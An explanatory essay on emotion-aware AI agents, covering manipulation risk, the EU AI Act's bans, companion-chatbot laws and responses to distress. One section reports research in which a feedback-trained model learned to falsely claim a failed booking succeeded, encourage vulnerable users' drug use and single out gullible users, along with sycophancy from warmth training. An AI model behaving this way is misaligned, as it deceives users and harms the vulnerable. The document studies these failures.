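These exchanges were all typed. The companions expressed emotion but did not have to detect any, because they were responding to the goodbye itself. The study shows that emotional appeals can delay people who want to leave, but not that an agent would persuade them more effectively by waiting until they sounded sad or tired. De Freitas and colleagues cite research on language models that tailor messages to people's psychological profiles, but those profiles describe personality rather than how someone feels at the moment.

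### Rewarding an agent for how the user sounds

A company can end up with a manipulative agent without anyone wanting one. Suppose the phone company trains its agent by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely in future. It wants callers to leave happier than they arrived, so it sets

reward = inferred pleasantness at the end of the call − inferred pleasantness at the start

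The agent can raise this number by fixing the bill or by saying it has. If it truthfully tells a caller that his refund will take two months, his score might rise by 0.1. If it says "That's all sorted", his score might rise by 0.5, whether or not a refund is coming. The reward depends only on how he sounds during the call, so training favours the lie, even though he will discover the truth when the next bill arrives. Training may also favour asking about his children just before hanging up, because the score measures how pleased he sounds, not whether he is pleased with the company.

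Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this kind of learning in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

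In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool had failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who described temptations such as drug use, and it learned to encourage the users who would reward it for doing so. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

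The model could also learn to treat people differently. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The average reward was then

0.98 × (reward from the other users) + 0.02 × (reward from the vulnerable users)

A model that can tell the groups apart can raise the second term without lowering the first. In the experiment, the model could distinguish them by written background that portrayed some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. A voice score for loneliness or exhaustion might give a phone agent a similar cue, though Williams and colleagues tested only text. Such targeting is hard to catch. If an agent mistreats 2% of callers, a supervisor who listens to 50 random calls has a 36% chance of hearing no mistreatment (0.98⁵⁰).

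Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give its developer false confidence. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experiment used a small model and simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so it shows that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in products. A milder form of the problem appeared in a public update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025 because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

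Accounts of manipulation that depend on what the manipulator thinks are hard to apply to agents like these. Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning, and found some signs of deliberate strategy, but more often the reasoning was distorted to justify whatever the training had rewarded. In Noggle's 1996 version, manipulators try to make people fall short of ideals that the manipulators themselves accept. A model whose distorted reasoning concludes that encouragement is good for the user may not fit that description. Klenk's indifference is easier to find, because the training selected replies for their effect on ratings, regardless of whether they showed users good reasons. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* calls this risk "unwitting manipulation", since people can create it with generative AI without malign intentions.

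An agent can also mislead unhappy users because its developer wanted it to be kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five language models on the rewritten conversations, then compared each with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warmer versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average.

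The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user wrote that they were sad, the gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 points without such a remark. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Training two of the models to be cold did little harm and sometimes improved their accuracy, so the warmth, rather than the retraining, seems to be responsible. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

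These users also stated their feelings in text, so the study doesn't show what a voice agent would do when it heard sadness. But it gives a reason to be careful about the calmer tone, which looked like the safest of the four responses. If a dejected caller says of a mistaken charge, "I suppose I have to pay it, then," an agent trained to be warm may be more likely to agree with him. The company could slow the agent's speech or remove jargon without training it to be warm, and could test whether its answers about bills remain correct when callers say they are sad.

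### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

Two of the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act deal with manipulation. They have applied since February 2025 and cover any AI system, whether or not it infers emotions. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a system only if all of the following are true:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
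3. Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique the systems use. The prohibition applies if the aim or effect is to materially distort those people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

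The Act does not settle the philosophers' dispute, but its preamble says that people may be aware of a manipulative technique and still be unable to resist it. An open guilt trip could therefore count as manipulation, contrary to Susser and colleagues' definition. A company can also violate the Act without intending harm, because the effect is enough. The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions, published in February 2025, apply this to training, with the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because it can use them to game human feedback. Williams and colleagues demonstrated something close to this. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation.

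The guidelines allow systems to respond to emotions. In the Commission's view, lawful persuasion may also appeal to emotion as well as reason, if it is open about its aims and gives people accurate information. Its examples of permitted systems include a music service that infers listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. An AI companion may also use emotion technology to be more engaging, as long as it doesn't otherwise manipulate or deceive its users and is unlikely to harm them seriously.

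The significant-harm condition excludes most of what could happen on the billing line. To assess harm, the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A tired caller who accepts a two-year contract he didn't want has lost some money and freedom, but probably not enough to meet the condition. EU consumer law on unfair commercial practices has no such condition, so it is more likely to protect him.

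His tiredness probably doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) either. The Commission excludes loneliness from that provision because anyone can experience it, though it adds that exploiting loneliness may fall under Article 5(1)(a). The same reasoning seems to apply to tiredness or sadness. The answer could change if the caller were deep in debt and the agent used the strain in his voice to sell him one expensive contract after another. His economic situation would bring him under Article 5(1)(b), and the harm could well be significant.

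Companion apps are harder to judge. An adult who stays for another 26 seconds has hardly made a harmful decision. But the Act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time, and Article 5(1)(b) covers vulnerability due to age. If an app talked a fourteen-year-old out of leaving several times a night for months, and she lost sleep and stopped seeing her friends, a regulator would have a much stronger case. The regulator would need records of the app's replies each time she tried to leave, and evidence that those replies kept her there.

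## Acting on signs of distress, illness or danger

A caller can also complain that the agent noticed how he felt and did nothing. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou tested voice systems as emergency dispatchers. Most of the systems could usually detect distress, but the systems hung up every time on a crying person who claimed to be fine. Most people would call that a failure of care in a human dispatcher.

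### The duty-of-care argument

The case for acting can be put in four steps:

1. Anyone who notices that a person is in serious distress or danger, and can help at little cost, ought to help.
2. Some AI systems pick up signs of serious distress or danger.
3. The companies that run these systems can help at little cost, for example by having the agent ask a question or give a helpline number.
4. So these companies ought to act on the signs.

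The first premise is hard to reject morally, although American law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers. The premise is strongest for a company that has encouraged people to confide in its product. The Decoder reports that Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. A company whose chatbot talks to someone night after night can hardly claim that his state of mind is not its concern. The phone company has a weaker duty, because people call it about bills. But if its software already scores voices to time retention deals, the company can't claim not to know when the scores suggest that a caller is desperate.

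Errors weaken the second premise. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose 0.15% of a million monitored people are suicidal, and software detects 90% of those 1,500 people but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 people who are suicidal and 9,985 who aren't, so about 12% of its flags are right. That rate is easily enough to justify showing someone a helpline number, but it is far too low to justify sending the police.

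Intrusion weakens the third premise, because the downsides of helping include any harm to the person. Prégent's surgeon, who had deliberately left her worries at home, would be worse off if an agent raised them, however kindly. She could brush off a private question, but not a message to her employer. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to make it separately for each response and show that the response helps.

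### Glasses that name expressions

Some autistic children have trouble telling what other people's faces express. Researchers at Stanford University developed Superpower Glass, which used the camera in Google's smart glasses to film the person the child was looking at. Software on a phone classified the expression, and the glasses gave the child a label such as "happy". Daniels, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* that families can wait 18 months for therapy, which is one reason to want a tool they can use at home.

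In 2019 Catalin Voss and colleagues published a randomized trial of the glasses with 71 children aged 6 to 12 who were already receiving behavioural therapy. Forty of them also used the glasses at home for six weeks, in four 20-minute sessions a week. On a standard scale of social behaviour, based on parents' answers, they gained 4.58 points more than the other 31. Scores on this scale have a standard deviation of 15 in the general population, so the gain was modest. The glasses group also did better on average on the three other main measures, but those differences did not meet the trial's standard for statistical significance.

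The parents knew whether their child had the glasses, which may have affected their answers. The children with glasses also practised with their families for 80 minutes a week, and the control group did nothing equivalent. The trial is fair evidence for the whole programme, but it can't show how much the emotion labels contributed.

A smaller experiment gives some reason to doubt that the labels were the main benefit. *Toward Continuous Social Phenotyping* describes 16 autistic children and 17 others who wore an early version of the glasses while identifying emotions in standardized faces on a screen. The groups differed only subtly in accuracy, though noticeably in their patterns of answers. If autistic children can already name such expressions almost as well as other children, they may need help with something else, such as knowing what to do next.

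The glasses avoid some of the usual problems with emotion recognition. A label for perceived emotion is useful to a child who wants to know how a face looks to others. The faces usually belong to relatives who have agreed to take part, and a father labeled "angry" can explain that he was squinting at the sun. Software that reads the autistic child's own face needs separate evidence. *The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism* (2020) was, to its researchers' knowledge, the first study to test publicly available emotion recognition services on children with developmental delays.

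### Hearing depression in a voice

Depression lasts for weeks or months, and doctors often miss it. In slides on the website of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Kintsugi, a company in Berkeley, said that only 4% of US primary care visits include screening for mental illness. It had developed software to detect signs of depression and anxiety from 20 seconds of speech.

In a 2025 study in the *Annals of Family Medicine*, Mazur and colleagues collected at least 25 seconds of speech from each of 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada. They trained the software on 10,442 of these people and tested it on the other 4,456, comparing its results with the PHQ-9, a nine-question form on which people report their own symptoms. Failory's *4 years in limbo*, a post-mortem of the company, gives a hit rate of about 71% and a false-alarm rate of about 26%. The sample was unusually large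 for this field. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research as mainly small pilot studies in highly controlled settings.

If 100 of every 1,000 patients are depressed, software with these rates flags 71 of them and 234 of the 900 who are not, so only 23% of its flags are right. That is good enough if the doctor responds by giving the patient a questionnaire. But the software was built to predict the result of a questionnaire, and a clinic could give the questionnaire to everyone. The software's advantage is that it takes no extra effort from patients or staff, which also makes it easy for a company to use on people who never asked for a diagnosis.

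Kintsugi also compared its software with clinicians' interviews and sought the FDA's permission to sell it as a medical device. On 11 February 2026 it announced that it was closing because it couldn't get permission in time, according to AI Directory. Failory reports that the company had raised $28 million and spent more than $16 million on the FDA process. Kintsugi then released its core work as open source. Other researchers can now test it, but a phone company could also try it on a billing line, where nobody has validated it and no doctor would follow up.

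More than 80 schools in Cincinnati assessed students' risk of suicide with a similar product, a Clarigent Health app that used a talking owl to help transcribe and analyse counselling sessions. The Cincinnati Enquirer reported in *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* that the company left its office and closed its website two months after the newspaper investigated it. A school that buys such a service needs its own plan for the students the software flags.

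Detecting depression doesn't guarantee a better outcome, even with an established questionnaire. In a 2020 trial, Ian Kronish and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 people with recent acute heart disease to no screening, screening with the results sent to their doctors, or the same screening plus access to treatment for depression. After 18 months, the groups didn't differ in quality of life or in days free of depression. Fewer than one in ten patients in the screening groups had raised scores, so most could not have benefited.

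### Drowsy drivers

Drowsiness is a physical state, and cars can detect signs of it from unsteady steering or from a camera that tracks the driver's eyelids. The camera has an advantage over emotion recognition because closed eyes are themselves dangerous. A driver whose eyes have been closed for two seconds can't see the road, whatever he feels. A scowl is harmless, so a system that reacts to one relies entirely on the feeling it infers.

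The EU has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers test them against a nine-point scale of sleepiness on which drivers usually rate themselves, and the system must warn at level 8, which means "sleepy, some effort to stay awake". Emotion recognition systems are rarely tested against people's own reports. The EU also requires the car to delete the data immediately after processing and forbids the manufacturer to share it with third parties. A false alarm has little effect on the driver, who hears a chime and can keep driving.

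Warnings to employers are more intrusive, but they may also prevent more accidents. In 2017 Michael Fitzharris and colleagues reported that, among commercial drivers whose vehicles had fatigue cameras, alarms in the cab reduced fatigue events by 66% compared with silent recording, and by 95% when the employer also received the alerts. They counted fatigue events, not crashes, and didn't randomly assign drivers to the conditions. Still, a manager who knows that a lorry driver is falling asleep can order him to rest, which protects everyone else on the road.

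### Trials of responding to emotion

Few trials have tested whether people do better when a system responds to their inferred emotions. Sidney D'Mello and colleagues ran one in 2010 with AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. One version inferred boredom, confusion and frustration from students' faces, posture and answers, then offered encouragement. Among 84 students, those who knew little about the subject learned more from this version than from the ordinary one, but only in the second of two sessions. Students who knew more didn't benefit. In 2018 Jeanine DeFalco and colleagues reported two experiments with a military training game that sent encouraging messages to frustrated players. The messages improved learning in one experiment but not the other.

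The most relevant positive result comes from Koko, an app on which people supported one another. Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock (2019) studied users whose posts a classifier had identified as signs of a crisis. The app gave all of them details of crisis services. It also asked a randomly chosen group what might stop them from using the services, and responded to their concerns. Reported use of crisis services was 23% higher in this group than among the other users. This suggests that a short conversation helps more than a phone number alone, although only 41% of participants answered the follow-up questions. The classifier analysed text, so the trial gives no evidence about tone of voice.

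### What the law requires companion services to notice

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*). Under the law, a company may offer a companion only if it makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm "expressed by a user" and refers that user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025).

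California's first law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires a referral if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). From July 2027, companies must also report their number of referrals each year and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

Under both laws, a company can comply by analysing words alone. New York's law defines "emotional recognition algorithms" to include software that reads text, voices or faces, but uses the term only when describing what can count as a companion. Someone who says through tears that she is fine hasn't expressed a suicidal thought, so a company whose companion ignores the tears probably complies. This could change if voice analysis became reliable enough that a reasonable effort would include it.

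A second Californian law, SB 1119, goes further for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the child's parents. According to the official digest, published by CalMatters (2026), the law also requires risk assessments from July 2027 and independent safety audits. A June version of the bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), would have required an alert within 12 hours, but only if the child's account was linked to a parent's. The company would also have had to tell the child beforehand that it might send such an alert.

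*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion bot laws that twelve US states had passed by September 2026. All of them require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and several also cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of a crisis, and Oregon also requires that clinical expertise guide the additional help.

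China proposed a much broader duty in draft rules of 27 December 2025. Providers of human-like companion services would have to be able to recognise users' states and assess their emotions and their dependence on the product. Providers that found "extreme emotions or addiction" would have to "employ necessary measures to intervene" (translation by Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If a user explicitly spoke of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation.

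The final Measures, issued on 10 April 2026 and in force since 15 July, dropped the general duty to assess emotions and dependence and the requirement that a human take over. Article 13 instead requires providers to identify risks to users' safety promptly. If a provider discovers that a user has extreme mood swings, its service must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows an intention to harm himself, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the provider must offer help and notify his guardian or emergency contact. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

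According to the state news agency, Xinhua (2026), the Measures require platforms to "detect emotional distress". They don't specify how, so a provider could again rely on users' words. But users can show "extreme mood swings" without words, and a provider whose voice companion ignores crying takes a greater legal risk in China than in New York.

None of these rules would require the phone company's billing agent to look for distress. New York and California exempt systems used only for customer service, and China exempts customer service that doesn't involve continuing emotional interaction. Of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, only Hawaii's lacks an exemption for business uses.

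### When one law restricts what another requires

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, restricts AI companions from 1 January 2027. They may not ask a minor unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response, or use information about the minor's mental health from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before.

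Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a companion on Monday that she wants to die, and mentions on Wednesday that she has given away her guitar. A friend would connect the two and ask how she was. The new law appears to forbid the companion from using what she said on Monday, and without it the remark about the guitar may not trigger the suicide protocol. The older law remains in force, so a company could argue that the protocol may still use Monday's conversation even though the rest of the product may not, but the text doesn't say so. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck raises a similar doubt about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

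Complying with the new law could also free a product from the older law's duty to detect suicidal thoughts, which the legislature surely didn't intend. The older law defines a companion partly by whether it asks unprompted questions about emotions, so if a company removes those questions to comply with the new law, its product may no longer meet the definition. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, points out that every user gets the child's version until the company establishes that they are an adult, so the gap could affect adults too. A court might well reject such a literal reading of the definition.

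Companies that operate in several countries face a similar conflict. China expects AI companions to respond to extreme mood swings, but the EU bans systems that infer emotions from voices or faces at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A German school that gave students a voice companion designed for the Chinese market would need to rely on that exception or switch off the emotion inference.

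### Asking, referring and reporting

The table lists possible responses to signs of distress, from the gentlest to the most drastic.

| Response | Who learns of the inference | Cost to someone misread |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the person is safe | nobody else | brief awkwardness |
| Give a helpline number | nobody else | brief irritation |
| Offer a trained human | a counsellor, if the person agrees | a few minutes |
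| Tell a parent or emergency contact | someone close to them | embarrassment, or danger if that person mistreats them |
| Tell an employer | someone who controls their income | possibly their job |
| Call the police | officers, perhaps neighbours | a frightening visit, occasionally violence |

An agent can ask a person directly about suicide when it has some reason for concern. People sometimes worry that asking will put the idea into someone's head, and Madelyn Gould and colleagues tested this in 2005. They randomly assigned 2,342 high-school students in New York State to a survey with or without questions about suicide, and those who answered the questions were no more distressed or suicidal afterwards. However, a "no" doesn't prove that the person is safe.

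Telling a parent may save a child's life, but it can also put a child in danger if the distress comes from abuse at home. Children who know about the alerts may stop confiding in the chatbot, and the company then detects fewer of those at risk. China's emergency contacts are a better arrangement for adults if users can choose someone they trust. There is much less reason to tell an employer about distress. The lorry driver is an exception because he may kill other people and his employer can take him off the road.

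Calling the police can itself lead to a death. About one in five of the people in the *Washington Post*'s database of fatal shootings by US police showed signs of mental illness. The 988 Lifeline, the main US suicide helpline, says that fewer than 2% of its contacts result in a dispatch of emergency services. Its counsellors usually find another way to keep the person safe, and they learn much more from a conversation than an agent does from an emotion score. An agent should still call for help if someone says he is about to harm himself or another person and won't accept any other help. The agent is then acting on what he said, and his tone of voice adds little.

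A caller to a billing line who has just heard how much he owes might say quietly, "I can't do this any more." The agent can ask whether he means the bill or is thinking of harming himself. If he is thinking of harming himself, it can stay on the line while it connects him to a crisis counsellor. If he means the bill, it can offer him more time to pay, without recording anything about his state of mind.

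## What the EU bans at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. When the phone company's agent transfers a caller to an employee, the same software could score the employee's voice for anger or boredom, but that would normally be illegal.

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not ban emotion recognition at work or in education. Marassi (2025), in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, writes that data protection authorities and civil society groups pressed for a ban, and that the European Parliament included one in its 2023 amendments. Parliament's version also covered policing and border control, but the ban in the final Act does not.

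### The four conditions

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions. A practice is illegal only if all of them are true:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The system infers a person's emotions.
3. It does so in a workplace or an education institution.
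4. The reason for using it is neither medical nor to do with safety.

The first condition determines who can break the law. A provider places a system on the market by first supplying it in the EU, whether for money or free, including through online access. Someone puts a system into service by supplying it to a deployer for first use, or by starting to use one they built themselves. "Use" covers everything afterwards, including uses the provider never intended. A company therefore breaks the law by selling software for ranking call-centre staff by mood. An employer who uses a more general product to do the same also breaks the law, even if the seller's contract forbids that use.

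Companies outside the EU must comply if they supply systems in the EU or if their systems' output is used there. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not trials in real-world conditions. People who use a system privately are also exempt from a deployer's duties, so an autistic man can wear glasses at home that label his relatives' expressions.

The maximum fine for violating the ban is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. A phone company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. No other violation of the Act carries a higher maximum. National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them.

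### Which systems infer emotions

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) refers only to systems that "infer emotions" and doesn't mention intentions or biometric data. The Commission reads the two provisions together and concludes that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice, a way of walking or a heartbeat.

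The ban doesn't cover text. It allows an employer to run software over an employee's emails to find out whether she is angry, but not to infer her anger from the rhythm of her typing. The evidence on accuracy doesn't support this distinction. In the experiment with the talking robot, a language model that read people's words matched their own reports about twice as often as the face software did. The distinction makes more sense as a protection of privacy, because people have more control over their words than over a tremor in their voice. A call centre that transcribes its employees' calls and analyses only the transcripts also seems to fall outside the ban, although data protection law still applies.

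Lawyers disagree about what counts as biometric data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the data must make it possible to uniquely identify a person or confirm their identity. The AI Act's definition leaves out that requirement, and the Commission concludes that it doesn't apply to the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that, under recital 14 of the Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. The narrower GDPR definition would let an employer score voices for anger with software that can't tell one speaker from another. The Commission's reading seems better, since an employer already knows whose headset the sound came from and doesn't need the voice to identify the worker.

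Under Recital 18, part of the Act's preamble, detecting a smile, a frown or a raised voice isn't emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. In the Commission's example, a broadcaster may count how often its news presenters smile at the camera. Software that labels a presenter happy is inferring an emotion. This distinction is close to the one between coding action units and naming a feeling.

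The distinction leaves some unpleasant practices outside the ban. A supermarket that paid bonuses for smiling could count its cashiers' smiles without inferring their emotions, but the cashiers would still have to put on smiles all day. Marassi also fears that sellers will call a product a smile detector when it estimates what employees feel. The Commission has tried to prevent one such relabelling by treating a finding that someone has an "angry attitude" as an inference of anger.

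The recital also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Software may therefore warn a lorry driver that he is falling asleep. But a drooping eyelid could mean that an office worker is tired or bored, and the ban covers only the inference that she is bored. A seller could change the label from "bored" to "tired" without changing the software. A regulator would then have to examine how the employer used the result to tell whether the new label was accurate.

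### If the software were accurate

The European Commission's *Recital 44*, which explains the ban, starts with the weakness of the science. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which correspond to three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues used to assess facial expressions. It then cites the risk of discrimination, the intrusiveness of the systems, and the power that employers and schools have over the people they would monitor.

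If a system could read what everyone feels perfectly, the scientific objection would disappear, and so would the complaint that it misreads some groups more than others. An employer could still discriminate by identifying the most anxious employees and giving them worse shifts. The system would also intrude more, because staff could no longer keep any feeling to themselves. The employer would have as much power as before, and employees who hated the system would still need their wages.

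In *Teaching without emotions*, Kupiec argues that the ban's main purpose is to limit the power of institutions. Some commentators worry that the ban will lose its justification as the technology improves, but he replies that even the most accurate system would let institutions watch people in ways that are hard to notice or contest. The Act supports his view, since Article 5(1)(f) sets no accuracy threshold and even a perfect system would be illegal. The Act also lets companies use the same software on customers, whose faces are no easier to read than employees' faces.

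Unequal power can't be the whole justification, though, because employers are allowed to monitor staff in other ways, such as timing their calls. The case for a complete ban seems to depend both on that power and on emotion readings being either unreliable or very intimate. Better software would make the readings more reliable but also more intimate. It would make the medical and safety uses more valuable too, which would probably bring pressure to widen the exceptions.

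### How the Commission applies the ban

The Commission interprets both settings broadly. A workplace can be an office, a car, a building site or a video call, and the ban protects trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education institutions include schools, universities and vocational colleges, in person or online, and the ban also covers admissions. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

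| Practice | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employer infers applicants' emotions during recruitment | illegal | hiring counts as work |
| An employer infers the emotional tone of a team from video calls | illegal | virtual workplaces count |
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger | illegal | they are at work |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | outside the ban | customers are not at work |
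| A learner chooses a language app that infers her emotions | outside the ban | no institution is involved |
| A university requires students to use the same app | illegal | the institution has power over them |
| A university tracks eye movements to catch cheating in online exams | outside the ban | it infers no emotion |
| The exam software also detects anxiety | illegal | it infers an emotion |

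An employer in the EU would break the law by using Hume AI's emotion scores to choose which of a job candidate's answers to review, even if a person made the final decision.

A phone company may score callers' emotions but not those of the employees who talk to them. It can do this by recording each side of the call on a separate channel and scoring only the caller's. Separating employees from other people is harder with cameras, and the Commission accepts that a system that monitors a football crowd for aggression will also pick up the security staff. It treats such systems as outside the ban if their main aim isn't to assess employees, but deployers must have safeguards and make sure that no employee suffers as a result.

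A manager could also use software to judge an employee by whether her callers sound calmer when they hang up. The software infers the callers' emotions rather than hers, so the ban probably doesn't cover this use. She could still lose a bonus if the software mistakes a bad phone line for anger.

The most contested example concerns training. According to the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may infer its employees' emotions to help them improve if it doesn't share the results with human resources staff and they have no effect on promotion or the working relationship. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that this exemption appears nowhere in the Act or its recitals. Kupiec accepts a similar exemption for role-play by student actors and teachers, reasoning that the ban concerns readings that can affect someone's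 position. That fits the worry about power, but Article 5(1)(f) doesn't limit the ban to such readings. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so an employer who relies on the exemption is taking a legal risk.

### Medicine and safety

The Commission interprets the two exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that its maker has declared it compliant with EU rules. Emotion recognition that helps an autistic employee understand her colleagues can qualify as medical. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the safety exception to prevent theft or fraud.

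Even then, the use must be strictly necessary, limited in time and in the number of people it affects, and proportionate to the risk. The employer has to consider whether something less intrusive would work, and the Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion first. The employer also can't reuse the data for other purposes. For example, an employer might measure the anxiety of someone who operates dangerous machinery, but couldn't later use the readings to judge how well she works.

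According to the Commission, an employer's wish to protect staff from burnout does not count as a medical reason. It says that general monitoring of stress is illegal, as are systems for detecting burnout or depression at work or in education, and it distinguishes such monitoring from treating a patient. The medical exception requires a specific need, but a stress programme usually covers everyone and has no end date. An employer can also learn about stress less intrusively, for example with an anonymous questionnaire. Marassi adds that companies' interest in well-being is closely linked to their interest in productivity, and the Commission notes that continuous monitoring through wearable devices may itself increase stress.

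The exclusion means an employer may miss someone who is ill and would have welcomed help. But screening with software like Kintsugi's would probably flag more healthy people than depressed ones, and would report everyone it flagged to their employer. The Commission puts medical examinations outside the ban, so a doctor may still use emotion recognition when examining a patient, including voice analysis that could be illegal in the patient's workplace.

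The Commission's view of stress also settles part of a dispute about definitions. Stress has physical and mental symptoms, and the Act doesn't classify it. Marassi infers that the Commission counts it as an emotion, because otherwise stress would fall outside the ban, as pain and fatigue do, and monitoring it wouldn't require an exception.

National governments may pass laws that protect workers better than the Act does, including laws against using emotion recognition at work for medical purposes.

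### Disputed cases

Sources disagree about whether the ban covers inferring intentions, as software would if it watched video meetings to predict which employees intend to resign. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban seems to leave out intentions, because Article 5(1)(f) and recital 44's statement of the ban mention only emotions or emotional states. The Commission, Marassi and the Dutch data protection authority include intentions. Kupiec writes that the article's wording explicitly covers intentions, but the article doesn't mention them.

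In its guidelines, the Commission says that "emotions or intentions" should be understood in a wide sense, but also that prohibitions with such high fines should have a narrow scope. The purpose of the ban favours the broader reading, because predicting that an employee will resign could harm her more than scoring her anger. A court that gave more weight to the wording could still decide the other way. The employer would be safe from the ban only if the software predicted resignations without first inferring that someone was unhappy.

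The EU AI Act doesn't mention moods. An employee may be irritable all morning without being angry about anything in particular, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks it unclear whether the ban covers software that detects this. It probably does, because the Commission reads "emotions" broadly and already includes attitudes. Exempting moods would also be impractical, since an irritable voice sounds much like an angry one and a seller could escape the ban by relabeling emotion scores as mood scores.

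Some products infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a program that transcribes meetings but can also infer how the speakers feel. The ban can still cover secondary functions. In the Commission's exam example, software that a university uses to catch cheating becomes illegal once the university also uses it to detect anxiety. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the function exists but nobody has turned it on. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that the capability alone may be enough when a product goes on the market. But the Commission elsewhere accepts that the provider of a general-purpose system often can't know where customers will use it. It expects such providers to forbid the banned uses in their terms, explain the restriction in their instructions, and act if they learn of a violation.

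A general voice model is a harder case. Suppose the phone company gives its employees a voice assistant that looks up tariffs and adapts its replies to the speaker's tone. When an employee sounds strained, the assistant answers more gently, without labelling or scoring the emotion.

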